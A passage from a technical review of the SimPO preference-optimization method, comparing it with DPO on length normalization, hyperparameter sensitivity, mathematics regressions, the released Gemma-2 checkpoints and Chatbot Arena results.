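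It's a poor test anyway, because the correction compares the length of a model's answers with the length of answers from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A model that writes less than GPT-4 Turbo tends to gain from the correction, even if preference training has made that model far wordier than before.

A fairer way to judge normalization is to compare SimPO's answer lengths with and without it. On AlpacaEval 2, normalization shortened Mistral-Base's answers from 2345 characters to 1868 but lengthened Mistral-Instruct's from 2067 to 2193. On Arena-Hard, it shortened the two models' answers by 18% and 21%, respectively. Normalization therefore usually limits the growth in length that summed log-probabilities cause, though it doesn't keep SimPO's answers as short as DPO's.

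The Mistral-Instruct result also suggests that shorter answers aren't the main benefit of length normalization. The summed variant's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were slightly shorter, but it still scored 13 points lower.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared SimPO with two other methods of length control across six settings and likewise found SimPO's results inconsistent. It suggests that the lack of a reference model likely makes SimPO less stable.

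### Adding normalization and a margin to DPO

If length normalization explains SimPO's lead, dividing DPO's log ratios by response length should improve DPO too. In the Mistral-Base setting, this change raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 21.0, close to SimPO's 21.5, and its Arena-Hard score from 10.4 to 15.2. Length-normalized DPO therefore achieved nearly all of SimPO's gain in that setting while keeping the reference model.

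In Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8 to 21.7. The similar lengths of winners and losers in this data would explain why normalization didn't help, but not why the win rate fell. That explanation is also hard to reconcile with the removal test, where summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them lowered SimPO's win rate more in Mistral-Instruct (13.0 points) than in Mistral-Base (9.6).

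Scale could also be part of the answer here, because length-normalized DPO needs a much larger $\beta$ than ordinary DPO. Meng and colleagues don't list the $\beta$ they used for it. Developers who have since adopted the method use large values, such as 5 in *Limite 1B* (2026).

Adding a fixed margin to DPO didn't help in either setting. The win rate rose only from 15.1% to 15.2% in Mistral-Base and fell from 26.8% to 23.0% in Mistral-Instruct. DPO's reference model already gives each pair its own margin.

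Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, tested length-normalized DPO more thoroughly. They trained Phi-3 Medium on a safety dataset, tuned all three methods over wide ranges, and used a reward model to score responses to prompts from a different dataset. They searched $\beta$ from 1.0 to 3.5 for length-normalized DPO and from 0.01 to 0.5 for ordinary DPO. The table gives each method's best results relative to DPO's.

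| Measure | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward score | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Response length | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| KL divergence from starting model | −26.0% | −20.7% |
| Win rate against starting model | +2.1% | +5.0% |

In this test, length normalization made DPO's responses noticeably shorter but hardly changed their quality. Length-normalized DPO won 49.5% of its direct comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 49.0%.

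The KL results look better than they are because Ahrabian and colleagues sum the differences in log-probability over each sample, so shorter responses lower the total. After adjustment for length, normalized DPO stayed roughly 12% closer to the starting model than DPO did, while SimPO drifted about 3% further from it than DPO.

### RainbowPO's component tests

Zhao and colleagues ran the most systematic tests. For RainbowPO, which was meant to combine the best parts of existing preference losses, they started with a tuned DPO model and added one component at a time. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own responses, labelled with ArmoRM, for three passes through the data.

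The tuned DPO model had a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 41.88. The table shows how many points each component added to ordinary DPO and to DPO with length normalization.

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | – |
| Fixed margin | −0.18 | −1.50 |
| Mixed reference | −1.70 | +3.18 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +1.65 |
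| Rejection sampling | +0.99 | −1.05 |
| Imitation term | – | −4.37 |

Contextual scaling adjusts each pair's reward difference according to how well the reference model predicts the pair's tokens. Rejection sampling selects which responses to pair. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

Length normalization gave the largest gain of any single addition to DPO and shortened the average answer from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. The raw win rate rose by only 0.08. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a second judge, the length-controlled win rate rose by 3.59.

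The fixed margin again failed to help DPO. Raising it step by step lowered the score steadily. This is why Zhao and colleagues think SimPO's margin really stands in for a reference model, and why they tried mixing the two. In the notation used earlier, the number inside the sigmoid becomes

$$\beta\big[(a_w - a_l) - \alpha\,(a_w^{\mathrm{ref}} - a_l^{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is SimPO, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is length-normalized DPO. In between, the margin required between the preferred and rejected responses depends partly on the reference model's preference and partly on a constant. An intermediate value worked best, raising the score from 44.27 with length-normalized DPO to 47.45. With the second judge, the gain was only 0.54 points.

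Changing the learning-rate warm-up and adding contextual scaling brought the full method to 51.66. When Zhao and colleagues removed length normalization from it, the score fell by 6.0 points and answers became 12% longer. Removing contextual scaling lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing the mixed reference lowered it by 1.1. So length normalization raised the score more in the full method than when added to DPO alone.

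Other results from the same experiments make normalization's effect on DPO look smaller. When Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO further for a comparison with SimPO, it scored 43.65, only 0.6 points below length-normalized DPO, while SimPO scored 48.40. Most of SimPO's lead over well-tuned DPO on this model therefore seems to come from replacing the reference model with a constant margin. Meng and colleagues' transplant suggests the opposite for Mistral-Base.

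The length of training also affects the comparison. After one pass through the data, SimPO scored 47.96 and DPO 37.95. Two more passes and the extra tuning raised DPO by 5.7 points and SimPO by 0.4, which halved the gap. Meng and colleagues chose a single pass because it did better in their preliminary runs.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In later work, length normalization has mattered most in methods without a reference model. *AMoPO* (2025) introduces one such method for training on several objectives at once and tests it on two Qwen2.5 models.

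| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw: with normalization | Without | Arena-Hard: with normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.5 | 40.5 | 64.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.9 | 50.3 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

These are raw win rates, so the length correction can't have caused the large drops on AlpacaEval 2. Scores on Arena-Hard barely changed, however, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark.

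Xiao and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPER, which, like SimPO, has no reference model, and scores fell on most of the fixed-answer tests they tried. This evidence is useful because these tests don't rely on a judge that might favor long or short answers. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats normalization only as an aid to stable training, and reports that its method still outperforms competing methods without normalization.

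In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), adding normalization to another loss improved average accuracy on fixed-answer tests but didn't significantly improve AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The model had only 360 million parameters, so these results may not carry over to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in most of the other tests.

The most recent evidence on DPO comes from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026), which combined length normalization with a penalty for changing the total per-token probability of the two responses in a pair. This raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 1.8 points on Mistral-7B-Instruct, 3.3 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.9 on OLMo-7B-SFT. Normalization without the penalty performed worse than the combination, so it accounts for only part of these modest gains.

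## Sensitivity to beta, gamma and the learning rate

SimPO's published scores come from models that Meng and colleagues tuned separately in each setting. Anyone who trains a different model has to retune the scaling factor $\beta$, the margin $\gamma$ and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights.

### The values that worked best

| Setting | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Required gap $\gamma/\beta$ | Learning rate |
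|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3e-7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5e-7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6e-7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1e-6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1e-6 |

Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and say these ranges generally work well in all four original settings. But two of their four best values of $\gamma$, 1.6 and 0.3, lie outside the recommended range, and the later run with ArmoRM's labels used values of both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ far outside the ranges. These results are consistent with the recommendation if values inside the ranges do nearly as well as the best ones. They probably do in Mistral-Instruct, because removing the margin altogether lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

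The required gap, the lead per token at which the winner meets the target, varies almost sevenfold. The geometric mean of the winner's token probabilities has to be 2.2 times the loser's in Mistral-Base, but only 1.13 times in Mistral-Instruct. The data may explain part of this difference. Mistral-Base pairs contain responses from different models, whereas both responses in a Mistral-Instruct pair come from one model and probably start with closer average log-probabilities. However, Llama-3-Instruct's pairs also came from a single model, and its best gap was 0.56.

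Some of these values are also at the edge of the search range. Meng and colleagues tried six values of $\gamma$, from 0.3 to 1.6, and four learning rates, from 3e-7 to 1e-6. The optimum in those settings could lie outside these ranges.

### Gamma: better rankings, then worse answers

Meng and colleagues trained models with different values of the margin $\gamma$ in the Mistral-Base setting. The share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly rose steadily as $\gamma$ increased, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose at first and then fell.

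A larger margin also made the winning responses less probable on average. This can happen because a larger margin keeps the gradient large on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and the gap between the two responses can widen even while both become less probable. For example, with $\beta = 2$ and a winner whose average log-probability is already 0.5 higher than the loser's, the gradient weight is 0.38 if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 0.65 if $\gamma$ is 1.6. Meng and colleagues found that this can eventually make the model degenerate. They suspect a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, but left this for later work.

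Ranking accuracy can't be used to choose $\gamma$, because the largest value would always score highest. Choosing it requires generating answers with the model trained at each value and comparing them.

Xiao and colleagues saw the same fall in the probability of preferred responses when they trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with SimPO under several combinations of settings. They also plotted SimPO's MT-Bench score against the margin $\gamma$ for a range of models and concluded that SimPO is highly sensitive to $\gamma$ and unstable across models.

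That plot is fairly weak evidence because MT-Bench separates methods poorly, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Small movements in the score as $\gamma$ changes could easily be noise. Xiao and colleagues were also introducing SimPER, a competing method they promoted mainly for having no such settings. The removal test is better evidence that $\gamma$ matters more for some models than for others, because Mistral-Base lost much more than Mistral-Instruct.

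### Beta: how soon a pair stops mattering

SimPO has no KL penalty, but Meng and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ still lowered its KL divergence, though less sharply than in DPO.

The gradient weights suggest why. The table compares the two configurations that Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Instruct.

| Winner's lead in average log-probability | Weight with $\beta = 2.5$, $\gamma = 1.4$ | Weight with $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 3$ |
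|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

Once the winner leads by 0.6 in average log-probability, a pair has almost no influence under the larger $\beta$. Under the smaller $\beta$, it still has about half its maximum weight, so training keeps separating the responses. A large $\beta$ therefore acts as a rough stopping rule for each pair, which should limit how far the model drifts.

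Less drift from the starting model didn't always mean better answers. In Mistral-Base, a smaller $\beta$ gave a higher AlpacaEval 2 score despite the higher KL divergence. Meng and colleagues report that a large value such as 10 worked better in some other settings, including Llama-3-Instruct. They suggest that staying close to a weak starting model may have little benefit. The starting scores of 8.4 for Mistral-Base and 26.0 for Llama-3-Instruct fit this explanation, but two cases are too few to establish it.

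Meng and colleagues measured KL divergence on the winning responses in held-out pairs, not on text that the trained model wrote, so their measurements could miss changes in the model's own output.

### The learning rate: chat scores against mathematics

After the release of the Llama-3 models, users reported that the models had become worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Meng and colleagues investigated by retraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct at different learning rates. The GSM8K and MMLU scores here are from ZeroEval, a test suite that gives the model no worked examples.

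| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, 1e-6 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Training at a learning rate of 5e-7 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 18.6 points and lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.5. Doubling the rate to 1e-6 added another 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowered scores by a further 19.6 points on GSM8K and 7.4 on MMLU. About two-thirds of the improvement in chat therefore came with little loss on the other benchmarks. There are no runs between 5e-7 and 1e-6, so it isn't clear whether the damage builds up gradually or begins suddenly.

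The learning rate probably matters so much because SimPO relies partly on a small one to keep the policy near its starting point. The Adam optimizer typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. One pass through roughly 64,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 500 steps, and doubling the learning rate roughly doubles how far the weights can move over that pass. Because Adam rescales gradients, raising $\beta$ fourfold is not equivalent to raising the learning rate fourfold.

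This sweep also shows that SimPO's lead over DPO on Llama-3-Instruct depends on the learning rate. DPO with ArmoRM's labels scored 48.2 on AlpacaEval 2, below SimPO's 53.7 at 1e-6 but above its 44.6 at 5e-7. The DPO model had also lost mathematical ability, so the results don't clearly favor DPO either. A fairer test would compare the best chat score each method can reach for the same drop in mathematical ability.

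The released model's drop on MMLU may be partly due to format. On a version of the test that puts five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with ArmoRM's labels scored 66.5, against 67.1 for the starting model. A model that had forgotten many facts should have done worse there as well. The loss in mathematics is harder to attribute to format, because GSM8K scores fell in both versions.

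Gemma-2 behaved quite differently, with little change at any of the learning rates tried.

### Mathematics under DPO and other methods

Other methods besides SimPO also harm mathematical performance. The table gives GSM8K scores from Meng and colleagues' main comparison, which used five worked examples in the prompt. These scores aren't comparable with the ZeroEval scores.

| Setting | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | CPO |
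|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 67.8 |

DPO lost 18.9 points on Llama-3-Instruct even though it has a reference model, slightly more than SimPO's 18.0. In Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base, however, SimPO ended up 5 to 7 points below DPO. A reference model doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its mathematical ability, though it may help in some settings.

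MMLU hardly moved in these tests. SimPO's largest loss was 1.4 points, on Llama-3-Instruct with PairRM's labels.

Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the mathematics losses, including the training data, the hyperparameters, a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing, and the falling probability of winning responses. In a chat, making one good answer less likely may do little harm, since there are many others. In mathematics, changing "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 5" alters one token and makes the answer wrong. If training makes both versions less probable, the model may move towards another wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues also favour this explanation, and point out that the preferred response to a mathematics problem is very likely to be the correct solution.

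An imitation term doesn't automatically protect a model's mathematical ability. Models trained with CPO, which has such a term, mostly kept theirs, but RRHF has one too, and its GSM8K score in Mistral-Base fell from 28.1 to 4.8.

### Adding an imitation term to SimPO

Meng and colleagues tested the same remedy on SimPO by adding an SFT loss on the winning response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

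They ran this on Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM's labels.

| Test | SimPO | SimPO with imitation term |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.7 | 64.1 |
| MMLU | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.9 | 60.5 |

Adding the imitation term recovered 8.4 of the 13 points that SimPO had lost on GSM8K, but it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points. Lowering the learning rate looks like the better remedy. At 5e-7, SimPO without the imitation term scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and stayed within 1.5 points of the starting model on GSM8K. The GSM8K scores come from different versions of the test, so the comparison is approximate.

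The weight $\lambda$ might explain why the chat score fell so much. The imitation term uses the summed log-probability, so its effect on each token doesn't shrink as responses get longer. For a 300-token winner with $\beta = 10$, SimPO's coefficient on each token is at most 10/300, or 0.033. An imitation term with $\lambda = 0.1$ would add three times that much. With a large $\lambda$, training would be mostly SFT, so one result can't rule out that a smaller weight would keep more of the chat score. SimPO's developers have also noted that adding an SFT loss improved results in some cases.

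### What independent sweeps found

Ahrabian and colleagues ran the largest independent search. For Phi-3 Medium, they tried every combination of four values of $\beta$, from 1.0 to 2.5, and six of $\gamma$, from 0.5 to 1.6, along with learning rates between 1e-6 and 2e-5 and either one or three passes through the data. This search and similar ones for DPO and length-normalized DPO took about 86,000 GPU hours in total.

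They looked at the whole spread of results as well as the best one, to find out what a user with a small tuning budget could expect. The three methods did about equally well at their best, but DPO fell behind away from the best settings. DPO's responses beat SimPO's in 47.5% of direct comparisons between the best models, and in 44.3% between models at the 75th percentile of each method's runs. Many of the DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model.

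Scores also varied relatively little with $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as the best starting point of the three, mainly because it is so robust to its settings. Xiao and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. The search on Phi-3 is better designed for judging sensitivity, because it covers a full grid and doesn't rely on MT-Bench. But it covers only one model trained on one dataset, so it can't show whether the best settings differ between models, which is the problem Xiao and colleagues describe.

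The best settings do seem to change. Ahrabian and colleagues advise a $\beta$ of 1.0 or 1.5 and a $\gamma$ of about 1.2. Their $\gamma$ is within Meng and colleagues' recommended range, but because their $\beta$ is lower, the required gap, $\gamma/\beta$, is 0.8 to 1.2, at or above the largest in Meng and colleagues' table. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute the difference in $\beta$ to the average length of the training responses. That is plausible even though SimPO normalizes for length, because an average over fewer tokens varies more, so shorter responses would tend to have larger gaps between them.

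Ahrabian and colleagues didn't include anything like GSM8K in their search, but they warn that without a reference model, a model trained with SimPO could drift far enough to damage its performance on other benchmarks. They suggest length-normalized DPO where that matters. The Llama-3 results support their concern, but DPO also lowered GSM8K scores, so it is doubtful that a reference model would be enough to prevent the damage.

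The best learning rate may vary even more than the margin. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, a 2025 paper on choosing training pairs, kept $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma/\beta$ at 0.8 and tuned only the learning rate. The chosen rates were 1e-6 for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 8e-6 for a Qwen model with 7 billion. The Qwen rate is eight times the highest that Meng and colleagues tried. But Çağatan and Akgün found that 1e-6 ruined Pythia 1B, which needed 2e-7.

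### Copied settings and reproduction problems

Most later papers don't search this widely, and Swift's defaults, a $\beta$ of 2.0 and a $\gamma$ of 1.0, have become a common choice. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) used these values for training sets of very different sizes, on the grounds that a $\gamma/\beta$ of about 0.5 was optimal across benchmarks. That overstates the evidence, because only Llama-3-Base had a best $\gamma/\beta$ of exactly 0.5 in Meng and colleagues' table, and the other values range from 0.12 to 0.8.

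Copying a learning rate is riskier. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) combined the usual $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a rate of 5e-7, which is typical of Meng and colleagues' runs. But it trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA usually needs a much higher learning rate than full training, so a rate this low may leave the model almost unchanged. When a paper reports that SimPO did little, it's worth checking whether the authors tuned the learning rate for their setup.

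Some failures to reproduce SimPO's scores come from the tokenizer or the evaluation software rather than the loss. SimPO's developers found that an updated Llama-3 tokenizer, used with the vLLM generation library, occasionally put two beginning-of-text markers in the prompt instead of one, which can change benchmark results. According to SourcePulse's project summary, *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, reproducing the AlpacaEval 2 scores requires version 0.6.2 of the evaluation package because later changes affect the results.

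According to the same summary, the Llama-3 models trained with ArmoRM's labels may struggle to produce structured output such as JSON, possibly because of forgetting. A user who needs a model to call other software would notice this quickly, but none of the three chat benchmarks tests for it.

### What to tune first

The learning rate should be tuned first, because it had the largest measured effect on Llama-3-Instruct and a bad value can ruin a model whatever the other settings are. SimPO's developers call it the most critical hyperparameter and suggest trying 3e-7, 5e-7 and 1e-6. They warn that a rate as high as 1e-5 can produce incoherent or endlessly repetitive text, though the Qwen result shows that some models tolerate nearly that rate. Each run needs a mathematics test and a few requests for structured output alongside the chat benchmark, because the Llama-3 run with the best AlpacaEval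 2 score had lost 21 points on GSM8K.

$\beta$ is the next hyperparameter to tune, with $\gamma$ scaled in proportion so that the required gap stays the same. The developers originally recommended a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5, but later passed on a suggestion from researchers at Meta that a value around 10 could work better. Both settings are worth trying on a model that has already had good instruction training.

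The margin can be tuned last. The developers now suggest a $\gamma/\beta$ of 0.25, 0.3 or 0.4 and expect only a modest gain from tuning this ratio. The best value in each of the four original settings fell outside that range, so 0.8 is probably also worth trying for a model trained from a weak SFT checkpoint, like Mistral-Base. *ξ-DPO* (2026) changes the loss to avoid the difficulty of setting $\beta$ and $\gamma$, replacing both with one number calculated from the reward gaps in the data.

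Tuning one setting at a time also takes fewer runs. Testing three learning rates, one alternative $\beta$ and two alternative margins takes six, compared with 48 for Meng and colleagues' full grid. *AlphaPO* used this kind of search to tune its own variant of SimPO, starting from SimPO's best known values, and often found an improvement within a few tries. This approach can miss settings that only work well in combination. It also depends on a sensible starting point, and TRL 0.25.0's default $\beta$ is a poor one.

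## The released Gemma-2 checkpoints

Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO is the strongest model Meng and colleagues trained, and the one they submitted to Chatbot Arena for human votes. They also released a version trained with DPO on the same data, which helps separate the effect of the SimPO loss from that of the data.

### Recipe and scores

Meng and colleagues started with Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter model that Google had trained to follow instructions. They sampled up to five responses from it for each UltraFeedback prompt and used ArmoRM's scores to form the preference pairs, as they had for Llama-3-Instruct. They then trained the model with SimPO at a learning rate of 8e-7.

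*gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, by Meng, Xia and Chen, gives the training time as about 100 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 13 GPU-hours. The card doesn't list $\beta$ or $\gamma$ and refers readers to the training script for them. *gemma-2-9b-it-DPO Model Card*, also by Meng, Xia and Chen, describes the same setup with only the loss changed.

| Measure | Original model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
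| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 51.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 38.1 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 40.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.4 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| MMLU | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Average length, AlpacaEval 2 | 1571 | 2016 | 1833 |
| Average length, Arena-Hard | 545 | 717 | 693 |
| Average length, GSM8K | 395 | 392 | 341 |
| Average length, MMLU | 515 | 624 | 441 |

DPO improved the chat benchmark scores nearly as much as SimPO did, so most of the improvement can't be due to the SimPO loss. DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 16.7 points and SimPO raised it by 21.3. On Arena-Hard the gains were 18.1 and 18.3. Both runs used the same starting model, prompts and ArmoRM labels, which probably account for most of the improvement.

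SimPO's remaining advantage over DPO is 4.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The raw win rates differ by only 0.5 points, so nearly all of that advantage comes from the length correction, as it did when Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM's labels. SimPO's answers were 9% shorter than DPO's. Both were longer than the original model's answers, by 17% for SimPO and 28% for DPO.

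Meng and colleagues also trained the model with SimPO at two other learning rates:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6e-7 | 71.7 | 58.3 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| 8e-7 (released) | 72.4 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| 1e-6 | 71.0 | 58.3 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

All three SimPO runs beat DPO by at least 3.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. SimPO has no real lead on Arena-Hard, where two of the three runs scored slightly below DPO's 58.9.

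On both GSM8K and MMLU, which are tests with known answers, the SimPO version's responses were 14% shorter than the original model's. The DPO version's were about the same length as the original's on GSM8K and 21% longer on MMLU. Accuracy hardly changed with either method.

### Why mathematics scores held

Training with SimPO at a learning rate of 1e-6 lowered Llama-3-Instruct's GSM8K score by 21 points but left Gemma-2's unchanged. Both experiments used UltraFeedback prompts, ArmoRM labels and the same version of the test. Meng and colleagues suggest that the two starting models differ in some underlying property, but leave the question open.

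Like SimPO, DPO lowered the GSM8K scores of Llama-3-Instruct but left those of Gemma-2 intact. The difference therefore probably comes from the starting models or the responses sampled from them, not from the SimPO loss.

Gemma-2 may tolerate a higher learning rate than Llama-3. For Llama-3, the damage appeared between 5e-7 and 1e-6. Gemma-2 may have a similar threshold above 1e-6, the highest rate that Meng and colleagues tried. Its GSM8K and MMLU scores were lowest at that rate, although the differences are too small to be strong evidence. The chat scores also fit this explanation. They barely changed between 6e-7 and 1e-6, so the lowest rate already gave nearly all of the benefit. A run at 2e-6 or 4e-6 would test the idea with little compute.

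The training pairs might also matter, because each model learned from its own responses and Gemma-2 started out better at mathematics (87.4 against 78.5 on GSM8K). If more of its sampled solutions were correct, training would less often have favoured a wrong solution or made a correct one less likely. But a nine-point difference in starting ability seems too small to explain why one model lost 21 points and the other lost none.

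### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Meng and colleagues report that on 16 September 2024 the SimPO version ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 36th overall.

The human votes suggest that the model learned more than how to score well with GPT-4 Turbo, which the model-judged benchmarks can't show. If that were all it had learned, it would have gained little from voters, who write their own prompts and don't know which model they are voting for.

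The votes don't show that SimPO is better than DPO, however. Meng and colleagues report a rank only for the SimPO version, so the votes compare the model before and after preference training. The SimPO and DPO versions were close on Arena-Hard and on raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates, so the DPO version might have risen about as far in the ranking.

The rise of 11 places also makes the improvement sound larger than it was. Chatbot Arena gives each model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other:

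$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

In September 2025, the SimPO version scored 1228 and the original scored 1208. A 20-point lead means voters would prefer the SimPO version about 53% of the time. It ranked many places higher than the original because many models had similar scores.

The lead is still unlikely to be due to chance. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of the Chatbot Arena data from June 2025, gives the SimPO version a score of 1230, with a 95% confidence interval of 1225 to 1236. The copy omits model names, but the entry that appears to be the original Gemma-2-9B-it scores 1206, with an interval of 1204 to 1209.

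The rise from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 converts to about 160 points on the same scale, eight times the improvement implied by the voters' preferences. The conversion is rough because AlpacaEval 2 uses different prompts and compares every model with a single opponent, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

AlpacaEval 2's judge preferred the SimPO model's answers to those of the baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, 65.9% of the time, or 72.4% after the length correction. A copy of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard on Hugging Face, which lists models up to March 2025, gives that version of GPT-4 Turbo a score of 1250 and the SimPO model 1216. These scores imply that people would prefer the SimPO model only about 45% of the time. Real users did find the model better after preference training, but AlpacaEval 2 greatly exaggerated how good it had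 become.

### Ranks after style control

Voters may favour long or neatly formatted answers whatever their content. LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), introduced a correction for this on Chatbot Arena. It adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models. Each $z_k$ measures a difference in style between the two answers, and $w_k$ is the effect of that difference on votes. The four style features are answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much bigger difference than 500 against 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient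 of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others.

Style control slightly improved the SimPO version's rank. In the copy of the leaderboard that runs to March 2025, the SimPO version ranked 66th without style control and 62nd with it, level in both cases with Gemma-2-27B-it, which has three times as many parameters. In Cherry AI's copy from June 2025, it ranked 85th without style control and 82nd with it, while the apparent entry for the original model ranked 103rd and 98th, respectively. The ranks are worse than in September 2024 mainly because developers kept releasing stronger models.

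A better rank doesn't mean that style gave the SimPO version no help, because the correction also moves the models around it. Its lead over the original model is more informative. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, recorded the two models' scores on 18 September 2025:

| Category of prompt | SimPO's lead over the original | Lead after style control |
|---|---|---|
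| Overall | 20 | 15 |
| Chinese | 40 | 27 |
| Creative writing | 33 | 26 |
| Hard prompts | 25 | 17 |
| Coding | 19 | 6 |
| Instruction following | 12 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 10 | −12 |

Boughorbel and colleagues argue that the improvement may come largely from polish and formatting. Their figures support this for coding, where style accounts for 13 of the 19 points, and for mathematics, where it accounts for the whole lead. But style accounts for only a quarter of the overall lead and about a fifth of the lead in creative writing.

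The mathematics result is also less certain than the overall one. The overall score, based on about 10,500 votes, has a margin of error of about 5 points. A category with a tenth of the votes would have a margin of about 16 points, which is more than a 12-point deficit. On GSM8K, where style can't affect the score, the SimPO version did no worse than the original.

The correction could also remove some real improvement. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that length can correlate with quality. For example, an answer that explains each step may be longer and more likely to be correct. Style control would then attribute part of the gain from better reasoning to length.

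### Looking for changes inside the model

Boughorbel and colleagues tried to explain the difference in scores by examining the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They used a crosscoder, a small network that breaks these activations into many simpler components called latents. Each latent ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text, such as computer code or a request for a translation.

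A crosscoder learns a single set of latents for two models, but gives each latent a separate direction in each model's activations. The length of a direction indicates how strongly the latent is present in that model. Boughorbel and colleagues compare the two lengths with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{(2)}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{(1)}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{(1)}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{(2)}\rVert\big)} + 1\right)$$

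where $d_j^{(1)}$ and $d_j^{(2)}$ are the directions of latent $j$ in the two models. A value of 0 means that only the first model has the latent, 1 means that only the second has it, and 0.5 means that it is equally strong in both. The crosscoders had 114,688 latents and used activations from layer 20 on 200 million tokens of web text and chat.

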